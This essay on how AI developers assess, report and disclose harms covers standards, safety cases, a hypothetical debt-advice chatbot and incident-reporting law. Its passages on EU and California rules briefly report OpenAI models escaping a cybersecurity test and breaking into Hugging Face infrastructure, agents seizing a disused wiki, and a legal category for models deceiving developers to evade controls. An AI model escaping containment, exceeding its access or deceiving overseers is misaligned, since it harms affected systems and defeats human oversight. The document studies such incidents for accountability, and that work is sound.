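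In May 2025, ISO/IEC published ISO/IEC 42005, a guide to AI system impact assessments (ISO/IEC, 2025). It covers how and when to assess the effects of a system's intended and foreseeable uses on individuals and societies, and how to document the results. Werner (2025), in *ISO Releases AI System Impact Assessment Standard to Support Trust and Transparency*, adds that it covers intended and unintended effects.

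Microsoft's 2022 Standard, for example, required a team to complete an assessment early on and have it approved before development started. The team then had to update the assessment at least once a year, before each new stage of release, and whenever it added an intended use.

ISO/IEC 42005 is guidance, so it does not set a level of harm at which a developer must stop. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42005* (2025) describes it as a companion to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. Companies can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, and Microsoft has a certificate that covers Microsoft 365 Copilot and other products. The certificate is evidence of how Microsoft manages AI, but it does not show whether Copilot gives good answers.

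IEEE 7010, published by the engineering association IEEE in 2020, focuses on wellbeing. Developers ask users and other affected people which parts of their lives a product might change. They then choose indicators, such as satisfaction with life, income or a sense of community, and track them over time. This can detect slow psychological and societal effects that testing the product's answers would miss. However, an indicator can change for reasons unrelated to the product, so developers also need a comparison group.

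The UK government has a method for finding unintended consequences in workplaces. Government Communications' *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025) grew out of work on Assist, a generative AI tool that staff in more than 200 public organisations have used. The method has five steps. An organisation sets up a group of people with varied jobs and skills, who look for possible risks, rank them, plan how to reduce them and keep them under review. To find risks, the group works through questions in six categories:

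- people using inaccurate or mediocre output
- people using the tool for the wrong tasks
- emotions and perceptions, such as fear of losing a job
- changes to how people work
- ethics, including discrimination
- loss of human contact and too much reliance on technology

The toolkit calls this a "pre-mortem", because the group asks what could go wrong before anything does. It gives the example of Marco, a fictional employee whose employer automates all his easy tasks. He is pleased at first, but the easy tasks had given him a rest. After months of only demanding work he is exhausted, even though the tool has done just what his employer wanted.

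The paper also questions whether human oversight is enough to make a tool safe. It cites research on judges who reviewed an algorithm's bail recommendations, which found that 90% of the judges' changes increased bias. This is a problem for the IET's suggestion that a person could check the AI's decisions. Microsoft's 2022 Standard sensibly called for testing whether the people in charge could oversee the system in realistic conditions. A developer that relies on human checks could report the results of such a test.

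### Safety cases

A safety case brings the evidence together in one argument. In outline, developers write one as follows:

1. They describe the system, its use and the context.
2. They make a main claim, that the system is acceptably safe for that use.
3. They divide it into smaller claims, often one for each hazard.
4. They attach evidence to each small claim.
5. Someone independent looks for gaps and for evidence on the other side.
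6. They revise the case when the system or its surroundings change.

Suppose a hospital claims that its software for prioritising patients is acceptably safe. One of the smaller claims supporting this is that the software recognises heart attacks, and the evidence is its results on the records of 5,000 past patients. A reviewer may accept these results but notice that none of the patients was over 80, a gap in the argument that a list of test scores would not have shown.

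Developers of the most capable models have become interested in safety cases since 2024. Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety frameworks, and that researchers at the AI Security Institute have written templates. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early cases would rely on "inability arguments", in which developers claim that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities. As models improve, developers will instead have to argue that models with those abilities will not cause unacceptable harm. Neither argument is evidence of fitness for purpose, because a model that can't help anyone build a weapon may still give bad advice about debt.

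*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists other kinds of argument, including comparative ones, in which the developer tries to show that the system is no worse than a baseline, such as a human doing the same job. Comparative arguments suit ordinary products better because their users usually have an alternative.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a safety case that includes ethical claims and is balanced, integrated and grounded (BIG). A balanced case covers safety alongside other ethical issues such as privacy and equity. An integrated case connects technical evidence with social and ethical evidence, and a grounded case follows established safety practice, such as paying attention to context.

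The BIG argument makes the dispute over the word "safety" less important for reporting. Habli's definition of safety excludes some social harms, but a BIG case can discuss them in the same document as safety issues. A reviewer can then see how one aim affects another. For example, a chatbot that stores conversations may detect that a user's mood is getting worse over several weeks, but it also holds more private information that could leak.

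The table shows how far these methods reach the IET's four harms. The entries are judgements, since the methods often don't name the harms.

| Method | Financial | Reputational | Mental health | Societal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IET's 2024 guidance | Damaged assets | No | Possible, as a long-term effect on health | Unfairness, as a type of AI failure |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Yes, as an effect on individuals | Yes, as an effect on individuals | Yes, as an effect on individuals | Yes |
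| IEEE 7010 | Yes, through income and work | Not directly | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden-risks toolkit | Hardly | Mainly the organisation's own | Stress and exhaustion at work | Discrimination and loss of trust |
| BIG safety case | If the developer includes it | If the developer includes it | Yes | Equity |

### Models with no single purpose

A model can only be validated for a stated use, and a general-purpose model doesn't have one. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) explains that it is hard to design tests that represent everything such a model may do, so it is hard to say anything definite about whether the model works. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) describe the same problem for safety engineers in *What's Your Context*. General-purpose models are now part of clinical assistants and driving systems, but established assurance methods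 assume a known context.

One solution is to divide the report between the company that trains the model and the company that builds a product with it. The model developer would describe what it tested and where the model tends to fail. The product developer would state the product's purpose and provide evidence that the product is fit for it. Microsoft's new Standard similarly separates models, platforms and applications. Microsoft has also joined the Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation launched to develop common specifications for checking AI along the supply chain.

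The division works only if the companies share information. If a charity tests its AI debt adviser and the developer then updates the underlying model, the charity's results apply only to the old version. Under the IET's guidance, the charity would have to repeat its checks before using the new version, so it would need advance notice of the update or the right to keep using the old one.

Dividing the report does not help with a chatbot that people can ask about anything, but its developer can learn the main uses from how people used earlier versions. When Microsoft analysed how people used Copilot, it found that health was the most common topic on mobile phones. Nearly one in five health conversations involved people assessing their own symptoms. A developer that knows this can't reasonably avoid medical tests by writing that its chatbot is not for medical use.

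A standard could require developers to show that a system is fit for its most common uses, and for rarer uses in which a mistake could do serious harm. They would have to state plainly that they had not tested the rest. People would still disagree about which uses qualify, but developers could no longer choose a system's purpose just to avoid a difficult test.

### Searching for unintended consequences

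No developer can meet the IET's demand for proof of "no unintended consequences", because the list of possible effects is endless. The government toolkit acknowledges that any use of new technology involves "unknown unknowns".

The IET's technical guidance is less demanding than its position statement. It says developers should show that the AI "cannot exhibit unintended dangerous behaviour" under all foreseeable conditions, including misuse and attack. Developers therefore don't have to rule out harmless surprises or events that nobody could have foreseen. But "cannot" is still too strong for a chatbot, because its developer can at best show that dangerous answers are rare.

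For each kind of effect, a developer can honestly report where and how it looked, what it found and how large an effect it might have missed. It can also list the effects it did not look for.

Engineers have ways to make the search systematic. The IET's guidance includes a traditional set of prompts for imagining how a function might go wrong, such as "too late", "part of" and "opposite". Applied to a chatbot that advises people in debt, they quickly suggest problems:

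- **Too late:** the chatbot mentions a court deadline after it has passed.
- **Part of:** it lists the user's credit cards but leaves out the unpaid rent.
- **Opposite:** it tells the user to pay the credit cards before the rent, which could cost them their home.

These prompts find errors in the product. A pre-mortem is better for finding the effects of a product that works, such as Marco's exhaustion. The team could then draw a bow-tie diagram to plan controls for each problem.

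A developer that searches hard for problems will usually find more of them, so its report may look worse than a careless rival's. A standard could reduce this unfairness by requiring a minimum set of searches for each type of product.

### An invented report on a debt-advice chatbot

The following example shows what such a report could contain. The product, the tests and all the figures are invented.

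**Purpose.** The chatbot helps people who have fallen behind on household bills and loans to list their debts, decide which to pay first and understand their options.

**Users.** They are adults in England and Wales, often anxious and usually alone with a phone. Some have limited English.

**Exclusions.** The chatbot does not advise on business debts or on debts in Scotland, where the law is different. If someone faces eviction within a week, it passes them to a human adviser.

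To test whether the chatbot works, the developer randomly gave 300 people the chatbot and another 300 a set of ordinary web pages. Three months later, 144 people in the chatbot group (48%) had arranged repayments they could afford, compared with 117 (39%) in the other group. The difference is nine percentage points (95% confidence interval about 1 to 17).

The developer needs this trial because advice may be harmless but still not help users. A chatbot that told every user to call an adviser might pass all the harm tests without helping anyone.

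| Harm | Claim | Search | Result | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Harmful advice is rare | Two debt advisers read 3,000 test conversations | None contained harmful advice | The true rate could be as high as 0.1% |
| Reputational (the user's) | The chatbot warns users before they choose an option that puts their name on a public register | 400 test conversations about such options | The warning was missing in 6 | Nobody knows who will check the register |
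| Mental health | The chatbot recognises a suicidal crisis and offers human help | 300 test conversations written with clinicians | It missed 9 | The trial was too small to show whether the chatbot causes crises |
| Societal | People with limited English get equally good advice | The same 500 cases in fluent and in limited English | Minor errors in 2% of the fluent cases and 5% of the others | The tests can't show whether councils will close advice centres because the chatbot exists |

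The societal claim has failed. Under a rule like Microsoft's, the developer would have to fix the problem or stop offering the chatbot to people with limited English. The results for reputation and mental health are harder to judge, because the developer has not said how many failures it would accept. It should have set those limits before testing.

The financial test found no harmful advice in 3,000 conversations, but a lot of harm is still possible. If the true rate of harmful advice is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 0.1%.

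Suppose people have 2 million conversations with the chatbot each month. At a rate of 0.1%, 2,000 of them would contain harmful advice. If each cost the user an average of £300, users would lose £600,000 a month. This is an upper limit and not a forecast, since the true rate might be close to zero. Even a rate of 0.1% might be an improvement on human advisers. If they gave harmful advice in 0.5% of similar conversations, the chatbot would do so at most a fifth as often.

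The limit also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones and that the two advisers noticed every harmful answer. If they would notice only 80% of harmful answers, the limit rises to 0.125%, or £750,000 a month. Using another AI model to check the answers would be cheaper, but Microsoft researchers have found that such grading can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety.

More testing would lower the limit, but slowly. To bring it down to 20 harmful conversations a month, the developer would need 300,000 test conversations with no harmful answers. At ten minutes each, reading them once would take 50,000 hours, or about 30 years of full-time work for one person. The developer could instead add safeguards, such as a fixed rule that puts rent before credit cards, and give evidence that the rule works.

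The developer can estimate total financial harm by adding up losses in pounds, although the same loss hurts some people more than others. Societal, reputational and mental health harms have no common unit like this.

For reputation, the developer has counted missing warnings. This count doesn't measure the damage, because the same public record could end an accountant's career and make no difference to a retired gardener. For mental health, the tests count missed crises, while a questionnaire would measure distress in points, and there is no obvious way to convert one into the other. Courts and health economists sometimes assign a monetary value to suffering, but the developer would first need to know how many people became ill because of the chatbot, which its tests can't measure.

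Whether a societal harm has risen or fallen can depend on how it is measured. Suppose an update cuts the rate of errors in advice from 2% to 0.5% for fluent English speakers and from 5% to 2% for people with limited English. The gap between the groups shrinks from 3 percentage points to 1.5, but people with limited English now get four times as many errors as fluent speakers, up from 2.5 times. The developer could truthfully report that inequality had fallen or that it had risen, so a standard would have to specify which measure to use, or require both.

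## Rules for reporting incidents after release

The developer of the hypothetical debt-advice chatbot could finish all its tests and still not know whether 20 or 2,000 conversations a month would contain harmful advice. Incident reporting can add to what the tests show by recording what happens to users. An incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, though each law or scheme sets its own threshold.

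Suppose the chatbot tells a tenant to pay her credit card before her rent, and she loses her home. Anyone designing a reporting scheme has to settle six things:

1. **Trigger.** Which events count? A scheme limited to injuries would leave out the eviction.
2. **Reporter.** The developer may never hear about the eviction, but the tenant knows, and so might the charity that offers the chatbot.
3. **Deadline.** An early report warns others sooner, but nobody may know the cause yet. Many schemes therefore accept a short first report and a fuller one later.
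4. **Recipient.** A regulator can order a repair. A body with no power to punish may hear about more mistakes.
5. **Investigation.** Somebody has to read the conversation, work out whether the advice led to the eviction and look for other users who received it.
6. **Publication.** Other developers can check for the same fault only if they learn about it.

### The OECD's definition and form

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has written a definition for governments to share. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, describe an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads directly or indirectly to at least one of these:

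- harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The notes to the list bring in all four of the IET's harms, although the list itself looks traditional. Psychological harm counts as harm to health. Damage to a person's reputation comes under rights, while damage to an organisation's reputation comes under property, as does financial harm. Harm to democracy can count as harm to communities. The notes matter because "property" in engineering usually means belongings, so two governments that adopted the same four lines without them could disagree about whether an emptied bank account is an incident.

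The OECD uses the term "AI hazard" for an event that could plausibly have led to harm but did not, including near misses. A "serious" incident involves a death or serious harm of the listed kinds, and each country can decide what counts as serious. Perset and Aranda add that several small incidents may together amount to a serious one.

The OECD then designed a form for reporting AI incidents. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, collected 88 possible questions from four sources, including an incident database and a portal for product recalls. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three sources and added 19 to fill gaps. Only seven of the 29 are compulsory.

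| Compulsory | Optional (examples) |
|---|---|
| Title | Date |
| Description | Country |
| How the AI system is related to the incident | Name and version of the system |
| Who is submitting the report | Organisation that developed or deployed it |
| Supporting material | Money lost, deaths, injuries or number of people affected |
| Severity | Who was affected |
| Type of harm | What anyone has done about it |

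A reporter can select one or more of seven types of harm: physical, psychological, reputational, economic or property, environmental, public interest or critical infrastructure, and human or fundamental rights. Three of the IET's harms (financial, reputational and mental health) each have their own type, and societal harm is divided between the last two.

The OECD article *From deepfake scams to biased AI* describes scammers who used AI-generated images and videos to convince a woman that she was in touch with Brad Pitt. She gave them €830,000. Someone reporting this case on the form could select economic and psychological harm, choose intentional misuse as the link to AI, and attach a news story. The report would be complete without the sum, the date or the name of the AI tool. It would help count scams, but no developer could use it to fix anything.

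The short compulsory list makes sense for a form that anyone can fill in, since a scam victim probably doesn't know which tool the scammers used. A developer knows which version of its product was running and when, so a standard for developers should make those fields compulsory too. The OECD's framework allows for that.

The optional question about the size of the harm lets respondents report money, deaths, injuries and numbers of people, but it has no scale for distress or lost reputation. Another OECD article, *Name it to tame it*, acknowledges that such harms are harder to quantify.

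### How medical device rules make harm reportable

US rules on medical devices show how a vague idea of harm can become something a company must report. Most chatbots are not medical devices, so this is a precedent and not a rule that already covers them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) narrows the idea in several steps:

1. **It sets a level of severity.** A serious injury is one that threatens life, does permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage.
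2. **It asks for suspicion, not proof.** A manufacturer must report when information reasonably suggests that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, even through a user's error.
3. **It includes some near misses.** A malfunction that hurt nobody is reportable if it would be likely to cause death or serious injury the next time.
4. **It sets a deadline.** Manufacturers normally have 30 days, or five working days if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.
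5. **It uses standard codes.** Reporters choose codes for what went wrong with the device and what happened to the patient. The patient codes include anxiety, depression and suicidal thoughts, so analysts can search for them.

A similar rule for chatbots could require developers to report a suicide, a suicide attempt or an emergency psychiatric admission if they have information suggesting that their product contributed. OpenAI would have had to report Adam Raine's death once it learned of his conversations, without conceding that ChatGPT caused it. Developers would not have to report that a user felt a little lonelier after a month. For financial harm, the threshold might be a loss greater than the victim's monthly income. For reputational harm, it might be a false accusation of a crime that reached an employer or the public. These thresholds would be somewhat arbitrary, as "permanent damage"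 is for a device, but companies could apply them.

Many medical device problems go unreported. The US General Accounting Office found in 1986 that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA, and that hospitals were less likely to report the more serious ones. Congress responded in 1990 by requiring hospitals and nursing homes to report deaths and serious injuries. Manufacturers must also keep records of complaints, which FDA inspectors can examine, and patients and doctors can send in reports. The FDA still warns against using the reports it receives to calculate how often a device fails, because it doesn't know how many events are missing or how many devices are in use.

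Most of the information still comes from mandatory reporting. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database come from manufacturers who are required to file them.

### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The AI Act has two reporting duties, one for high-risk systems and one for the most capable general-purpose models. Both use the same definition of a "serious incident", which resembles the OECD's: an incident that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the outcomes below. The deadlines shown are from Article 73, which covers high-risk systems.

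| Outcome | Latest date for a report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after the company becomes aware |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to someone's health | 15 days |
| Infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

A company may have to report sooner, because the duty begins when it establishes a link between the incident and its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause without first telling the authorities.

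Serious mental illness fits naturally under harm to health. Discrimination can count as an infringement of fundamental rights, so a developer might have to report a hiring tool that rejects women, although the women could not claim compensation under the Product Liability Directive for discrimination alone. The Act omits the OECD's category of harm to "communities", which would most obviously cover a general loss of trust in elections. Reputational damage counts only if it involves a breach of rights law. It is doubtful whether financial loss counts, because the definition refers to "property" without the OECD's note that this includes money.

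Official guidance could settle that last point. The European Commission's consultation page, *AI Act* (2025), introduced draft guidance and a reporting template in September 2025. According to Latham & Watkins, the draft explains what makes an incident serious and how the reporting duty fits with those under other EU laws. The Commission listed the guidance as in preparation when it proposed amending the Act, and no final version seems to have followed.

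Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but European Union amendments to the Act that came into force a few days earlier postponed the main rules on high-risk systems. A timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The law firm Steptoe says that dates the amendments do not address stay the same, so Article 73 may formally apply already. But the reporting duty falls only on providers of high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk have been postponed, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

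Even then, many products will be exempt. Under the European Union's amendments, the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly, apart from systems intended for public authorities. A company that sells a hiring tool in November 2027 and never redesigns it might never have to report an incident.

Reports normally go to a national regulator. But under the amendments, a company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model generally reports to the Commission's AI Office, which passes the information on.

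The second duty covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Their developers must tell the AI Office about serious incidents "without undue delay". This duty has applied since August 2025 and was not postponed by the amendments. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice have between two and 15 days to report, depending on the outcome, and the code covers harm to mental as well as physical health. When a chatbot contributes to a suicide, this duty is more relevant than the first, because most chatbots are not high-risk systems.

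OpenAI has already reported at least two incidents to the Commission, neither about a user's health or money. In July 2026 its models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones.

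In the other incident, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki. Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that nobody died and critical infrastructure kept running, so the event does not obviously meet the Act's definition. The Commission has not said which article OpenAI filed under. Hennis thinks the code of practice made filing easier, because its signatories recognise that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Under the code, companies should also consider near misses when they reassess risks. The Act does not mention near misses, so a company may have to consider one without having to report it.

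Filing an incident report can still bring scrutiny. By late November, the European Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### California, New York and Congress

California passed two laws in 2025 that treat safety in almost opposite ways. SB 53 is about catastrophe. Developers of the largest models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event qualify:

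- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also involve a listed danger, such as help with a biological weapon or an unsupervised cyberattack. Financial harm can therefore trigger a report, but only if it is enormous. The losses from Robodebt would not have qualified even if an AI model had calculated the debts, because unlawful debt collection is not on the list. The Hugging Face break-in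 probably would not qualify either, because nobody was hurt, unless the models had also deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes.

Legislators passed SB 243, which covers companion chatbots, after the deaths of several young users. Companies must have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. From July 2027, they must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referrals their chatbots made and what procedures they follow. The reports must not contain personal information, and the office will publish data from them.

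Like OpenAI's weekly counts, the yearly number of referrals reported under SB 243 will be hard to interpret without the detector's error rates. A company whose detector misses many cases would report a reassuringly low number, and the number will rise if the product gains users. Neither Californian law would normally require a company to report one user's suicide, because SB 53 covers catastrophes and loss of control, and SB 243 requires a count of referrals.

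New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. After amendments in 2026, its definitions closely follow those in California's SB 53, but developers get only 72 hours to report an incident. The act takes effect in January 2027.

No federal law imposes a general duty to report AI incidents. Wei and Heim list bills from 2024 that would have directed NIST, the standards agency, to set up or explore voluntary reporting. Members of Congress have since proposed wider laws on advanced AI, but none had passed by early December 2026.

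The table shows which of the IET's harms can lead to a report. The entries for the laws are interpretations of their definitions, and no court has yet ruled on these points.

| Scheme | Financial | Reputational | Mental health | Societal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD definition (not binding) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Unclear | Only through a breach of rights law | Yes, if serious | Discrimination and other breaches of rights law |
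| SB 53 and RAISE | Only above $1 billion, from listed dangers | No | No | No |
| SB 243 | No | No | Yearly count of crisis referrals | No |
| US medical device rules | No | No | Only if it meets the test for serious injury | No |

### What incident databases can count

Several organisations collect incidents without waiting for companies to report them. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public, and its editors check them. Stanford University's AI Index reported that the database gained 233 incidents in 2024, 56.4% more than in 2023. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor searches news stories from well-known outlets and sorts them by type of harm.

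These collections prove that a kind of harm happens, and they give developers good examples for planning tests. They are a poor guide to how common each kind is, because they include only what somebody noticed and thought worth publishing. A celebrity scam that costs one woman €830,000 is more likely to make the news than a wrong answer that costs somebody £80.

Suppose AI systems contribute to 20 deaths and 20,000 small financial losses in a year. If newspapers cover half of the deaths and one in 2,000 of the losses, a database built from the news will contain ten of each. A reader would conclude that the two were equally common, even though there were a thousand times more losses. The growth in the total number of entries is just as hard to interpret, because journalists have become more interested in AI.

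Some of the IET's harms may hardly appear, because the victim never learns of a false accusation or because nobody writes a news story about a user becoming lonelier. The OECD monitor's severity scale is also biased. Perset and colleagues describe it as mostly about physical harm, running from hazard to injury to death, so it has no obvious place for the loss of someone's savings.

Wei and Heim add that independent databases often lack the technical detail needed to prevent a repeat, and that most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society rather than the companies that hold the records. Good coverage is possible where many people have a reason to report. One study they cite estimated that US aviation's reporting systems captured 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife, using information from at least ten systems besides the main one.

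### Learning and punishment

Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine US industries, including nuclear power, aviation, pesticides and healthcare. They identify seven choices:

- whether the aim is to learn from incidents or to hold someone accountable
- who reports, and to whom
- whether the system covers safety, security or rights
- whether it covers only actual harm, or also near misses and known flaws
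- whether reporting is voluntary or compulsory
- whether reporters can be anonymous
- what happens after a report

Whether a reporting system is meant to help people learn from incidents or to hold companies accountable affects most other choices about its design. A pilot will not volunteer a mistake if he expects a fine, but a company may not fix one unless it faces a penalty. Wei and Heim found that few systems achieve both aims, and they suggest building a separate system for each.

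The best-known system for learning from incidents is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received over two million reports from pilots and other aviation staff since 1975. The space agency NASA runs it, removes names from the reports and has no power over airlines. With some exceptions, the aviation regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone. When the US rail regulator copied the idea, only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. An AI scheme could easily attract just as few developers, because they compete fiercely, guard technical details and have almost no unions to help run it. Relying on voluntary reports alone is therefore risky.

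There is some evidence that compulsory reporting reduces financial harm. A study of US state laws found that requiring companies to report data breaches to the state's attorney general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report these breaches even when thieves had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer complaints about data breaches. A reporting rule that covered "societal harm" without defining it further would give companies a much larger loophole.

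People who are harmed also need an obvious place to report it. In a European survey, 81% of consumers who reported a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a public authority. Users of the debt chatbot would probably complain to the charity that offers it, so the charity should be required to pass complaints to the developer, or at least have an easy way to do so.

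The IET's four harms would also concern different regulators. US companies already face at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements from 22 federal agencies, some of which overlap. A better model is the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of oil spills, rail accidents and other emergencies at a single contact point and sends each to the right agency. An AI reporting office could do the same, so a wide definition of safety would not require one regulator to handle every harm, which was Albergotti's fear.

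### Too many reports, and harms without an event

Near misses are far more common than disasters, which makes them useful but hard to keep up with. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. OpenAI's estimates imply that over a million chatbot users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning. If each case led to an incident report, there would be as many reports in about two weeks as aviation's voluntary reporting has produced in half a century, and most would go unread.

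A workable scheme would have companies report each serious event individually, keep minor ones in their own records, and report a minor problem only when it becomes more frequent. EU law already requires this "trend reporting" for medical devices. Suppose the debt chatbot normally gets 400 complaints a month about wrong advice. If complaints arrive independently and use stays steady, the monthly total will usually vary by about 20 either way (the square root of 400). A total above 460 would happen by chance only about once in 50 years, so it would be a good trigger for a report. If an update made the advice slightly worse and pushed complaints above 460, the company would have to tell the regulator even if no single user had lost much money.

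Trend reporting also helps with harms that build up slowly, but only if they leave some record. People who gradually stop seeing friends are unlikely to complain to a developer about it. The OECD's "series of events" wording would allow a report on such a harm, but it does not help anyone notice it. For loneliness or loss of skill, a yearly report on surveys and experiments would work better than an incident form, though even that would not show how much one product contributed to a loss of trust in elections.

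### Privacy and legal risk

Investigators often need the conversation itself, because a report that a chatbot "gave unsafe advice" is of little use without the user's question and the chatbot's answer. But conversations about debt or suicide are among the most private records a company holds, and removing the user's name may not hide their identity if they described their job, town and family. People who expect their conversations to be reported to the authorities may also stop confiding in the chatbot, including people it would have referred to a crisis line.

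SB 243 avoids this problem by collecting only totals, but totals reveal little about what went wrong. As a compromise, companies could publish a short summary without personal details and keep a confidential file that investigators can open in serious cases, with the user's or family's consent where possible. For a minor event, the company could report the type of error and a reconstructed example instead of the real conversation.

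Companies have a realistic worry that a candid report will become evidence against them. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports. Firms that fear lawsuits may also write less down, which would harm the investigation and leave future victims with less evidence. California has partly addressed this concern by exempting SB 53 reports from its public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027, so outsiders may learn that an incident happened without learning which model was involved.

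Full secrecy for incident reports would go too far, because companies can already keep the facts of a case private by settling it. The FDA has a better compromise for medical devices, under which a report does not count as an admission that the device caused the harm. A similar rule for AI could protect the act of reporting while leaving chat logs and test results available to a court. A bereaved family would lose no evidence they need to prove their case, and a company that suspected its chatbot had contributed to a death would have less reason to wait until it was sure before reporting it.

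## What studies of developers' own reports have found

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, required everyone who submitted a paper to describe the work's possible effects on society, good and bad. This was close to the IET's idea that developers should report unintended consequences. These "broader impact" statements did not count towards the page limit. Official guidance on them was limited, according to *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021).

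*Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) describes how NeurIPS enforced the rule. Reviewers had to check whether authors had adequately addressed broader impacts, but the conference would not reject a paper for a poor statement alone. Reviewers could also flag ethical concerns, and a flagged paper with strong technical reviews went to a group of ethics advisers. The advisers saw only 13 of the more than 9,000 papers submitted that year, or about one in 700. The conference rejected four of the 13 and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data.

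Researchers then studied what authors had written. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* sorted a sample of statements by theme. Authors wrote about bias, privacy, jobs and the environment, among other things, and varied in how specific and certain they were. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), by another team, collected the statements from all the accepted papers, about 1,900 in total, and compared authors by country, type of employer and subject. It concluded that authors need a reason to take the exercise seriously, clear guidance on what to write, and open discussion of the results.

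Neither team checked whether the predicted effects later happened, so the statements are evidence of what researchers were willing to write, but not of whether writing it prevented harm.

NeurIPS dropped the requirement after one year. From 2021, authors instead marked on a checklist whether they had discussed any potential negative effects on society. These answers are quicker to review than a written statement but give readers less information.

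Companies should find the task easier in one way, because a chatbot's developer can learn about its effects from users, complaints and conversation logs, while a researcher writing a theoretical paper can only guess. But a company also has a stronger motive to play down what it finds, because it has sales to protect.

### What the companies test

The system cards that OpenAI and Anthropic publish with new models contain far more evidence than the NeurIPS statements did. Google splits similar material between short model cards and longer safety reports. The table summarises how these documents and the companies' safety frameworks cover the IET's four harms. Its entries are judgements, since the companies do not organise their tests by these categories.

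| Harm | Nearest tests | Published results | Public rule that could delay a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | OpenAI: help with fraud, and unauthorised transactions by agents. Anthropic: requests that break its usage policy | Yes, for behaviour in tests | Only for economic damage on a catastrophic scale |
| Reputational (other people's) | OpenAI: invented facts and misuse of personal data | Yes, for those tests | None |
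| Mental health | OpenAI: self-harm, emotional reliance, psychosis and mania. Anthropic: suicide and self-harm | Yes, for answers to test prompts | None with a public pass mark |
| Societal | Anthropic: bias, elections and influence campaigns. Google: harmful manipulation | Yes | Google's threshold for manipulation |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model is much less likely than its predecessor to take actions such as unauthorised transactions. This finding is useful to someone who lets an agent use their bank account, but less useful to someone who asks for advice about debt, because an agent can stay within its authority and still recommend paying the wrong bill first.

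Reputational harm gets the least direct attention. A general test of invented facts would count a false accusation of embezzlement the same as a wrong publication date, so its score would not show how often a model falsely accuses people. ChatGPT, for example, falsely linked the radio host Mark Walters to a fraud case.

### Mental health tests since October 2025

OpenAI changed its practice most clearly on mental health. It already tested answers about suicide and self-harm, and in October 2025 it decided to add two subjects to the standard safety tests it runs before releasing a model. OpenAI describes them in its card for GPT-5.1 as unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, and situations in which a user may be experiencing isolated delusions, psychosis or mania.

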